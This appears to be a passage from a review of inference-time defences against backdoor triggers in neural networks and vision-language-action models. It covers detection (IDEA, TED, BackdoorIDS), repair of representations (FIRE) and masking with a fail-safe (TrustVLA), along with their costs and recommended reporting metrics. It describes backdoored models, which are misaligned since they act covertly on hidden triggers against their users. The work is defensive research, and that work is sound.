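When IDEA flags a step, it sends a person the step and the part of the screen that changed the hidden state most. For three attacks, the centre of this region lay inside the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms. For a fourth attack, which made the model type text, this was true in only 49%. Kou and colleagues chose not to let the model retry the step, because a backdoored model could repeat the attack.

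### Repairing the answer

Some systems can't refuse an input or wait for a person to check it. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, give the example of a car that still has to identify a traffic sign when a trigger is stuck to it.

FIRE tries to recover the right answer by removing the trigger's effect from the hidden representation. It receives a stream of inputs that a detector has already flagged. At several layers, it compares the average representation of the flagged inputs with that of 100 clean ones, and also with that of blurred, recoloured copies of the flagged inputs. The two differences together give an estimate of the trigger's direction, *b*. FIRE then replaces the input's representation *h* with

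*h* − *b*

and runs the rest of the network. It starts at the earliest layer and stops as soon as the answer changes.

The estimate improves with more flagged inputs. Across seven attacks on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, FIRE correctly labelled 22% of triggered pictures using one flagged input and 73% using ten. When Ahlers and colleagues computed the direction from 100 pairs of pictures with and without the trigger, removing it at the best layer brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 tests. Estimating the direction therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than removing it.

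They also tested what happens when the detector makes mistakes. When 90% of the flagged inputs were triggered and 10% were clean, accuracy on the tenth triggered picture fell by an average of 1.22 percentage points. When 80% were triggered, it fell by an average of 4.25 points. The change ranged from a loss of 12.4 points for warping to a gain of 5.7 points for an overlay.

The 90% and 80% in this test are precision, not detection rates, and precision may be far lower in a system in use. In the million-input example it was 0.18%, so there is less than a 2% chance that any of the first ten flagged inputs carries a trigger. If none does, the estimated direction would describe unusual clean pictures. FIRE also looks for a layer at which the answer changes, and any change to a correct answer on a clean input is a mistake. Ahlers and colleagues report accuracy only for triggered inputs, so the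 damage to wrongly flagged clean inputs is unknown. FIRE looks better suited to an attack in progress, when many inputs carry triggers. If one input in five did, TED's FRR of 5.5% would give a precision of 82%.

A repair is safer if the system checks it first. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that control robots. Its detector follows a measure of uncertainty from layer to layer. When the anomaly score passes the threshold, the system hides small candidate regions of the camera image one at a time and recomputes the score for each. If hiding a region of at most about 6% of the image brings the score back to normal, the system paints over that region and the robot continues. If no region does, it enters a fail-safe state.

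Under the BadVLA attack, Fu and colleagues' method raised the share of triggered runs that completed their task from 0% to between 84.0% and 97.6% across four sets of tasks. Success without a trigger changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so false alarms did little harm on these tasks. The method depends on the trigger being small and visible. If the trigger covers the whole image, they aim only to reach the fail-safe state.

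### Time, memory and access

Some methods run on every input and others only on suspicious ones. This difference affects the total computing time more than the time per check does.

| Method | Runs on | Added time per input |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS, small encoders | Every input | 0.03 s |
| BackdoorIDS, LLaVA | Every input | 3.2 s |
| IDEA, first stage | Every step | 0.034 s |
| IDEA, second stage | About 3% of clean steps in the timing test, nearly all triggered ones | 0.79 s |
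| FIRE | Flagged inputs | 0.011 to 0.027 s |

BackdoorIDS encodes a long series of masked copies of each picture, which adds about a third to the 9.9 seconds that LLaVA itself takes. Huang and colleagues consider this delay acceptable. For a million pictures a day, the check alone would keep 37 graphics cards busy around the clock. IDEA adds 9% to 10% to the average time of a clean step, but a step that reaches the second stage takes about twice as long as usual. FIRE took a few hundredths of a second, while ZIP, an earlier repair method that cleans the picture itself with an image generator, took 1.4 to 1.6 seconds.

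Mo and colleagues expect TED to be faster than Beatrix, SCAn and STRIP because its features are simple, but they give no timings. TED's memory use depends on the size of the layers it reads. In a standard 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, the 17 convolutional layers that TED reads produce about 557,000 numbers per picture. At four bytes each, 200 stored pictures take about 450 megabytes, and 1,000 take 2.2 gigabytes. Larger pictures take more. Reading only a quarter of the layers would reduce memory use but might make detection worse.

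TrustVLA needs the model's attention weights as well as its hidden representations. Customers of an online service can see neither, so they have to rely on the provider to run a path-based detector.

### Figures a paper should report

A defender could judge a detector for a particular system from a fairly short set of figures:

- the detection rate and realised FRR at a threshold set from clean inputs alone, for preset rates of 5%, 1% and, if the test is large enough, 0.1%
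- the number of inputs behind each rate, with separate counts for ordinary inputs, inert triggers and working triggers
- the FRR on a model with no backdoor
- the spread of both rates over several calibration sets and several separately trained networks
- the number of false rejections per million clean inputs, and the precision at a stated prevalence
- the share of triggered inputs that both pass the detector and activate the backdoor
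- the added time and memory, and the layers that the detector has to read
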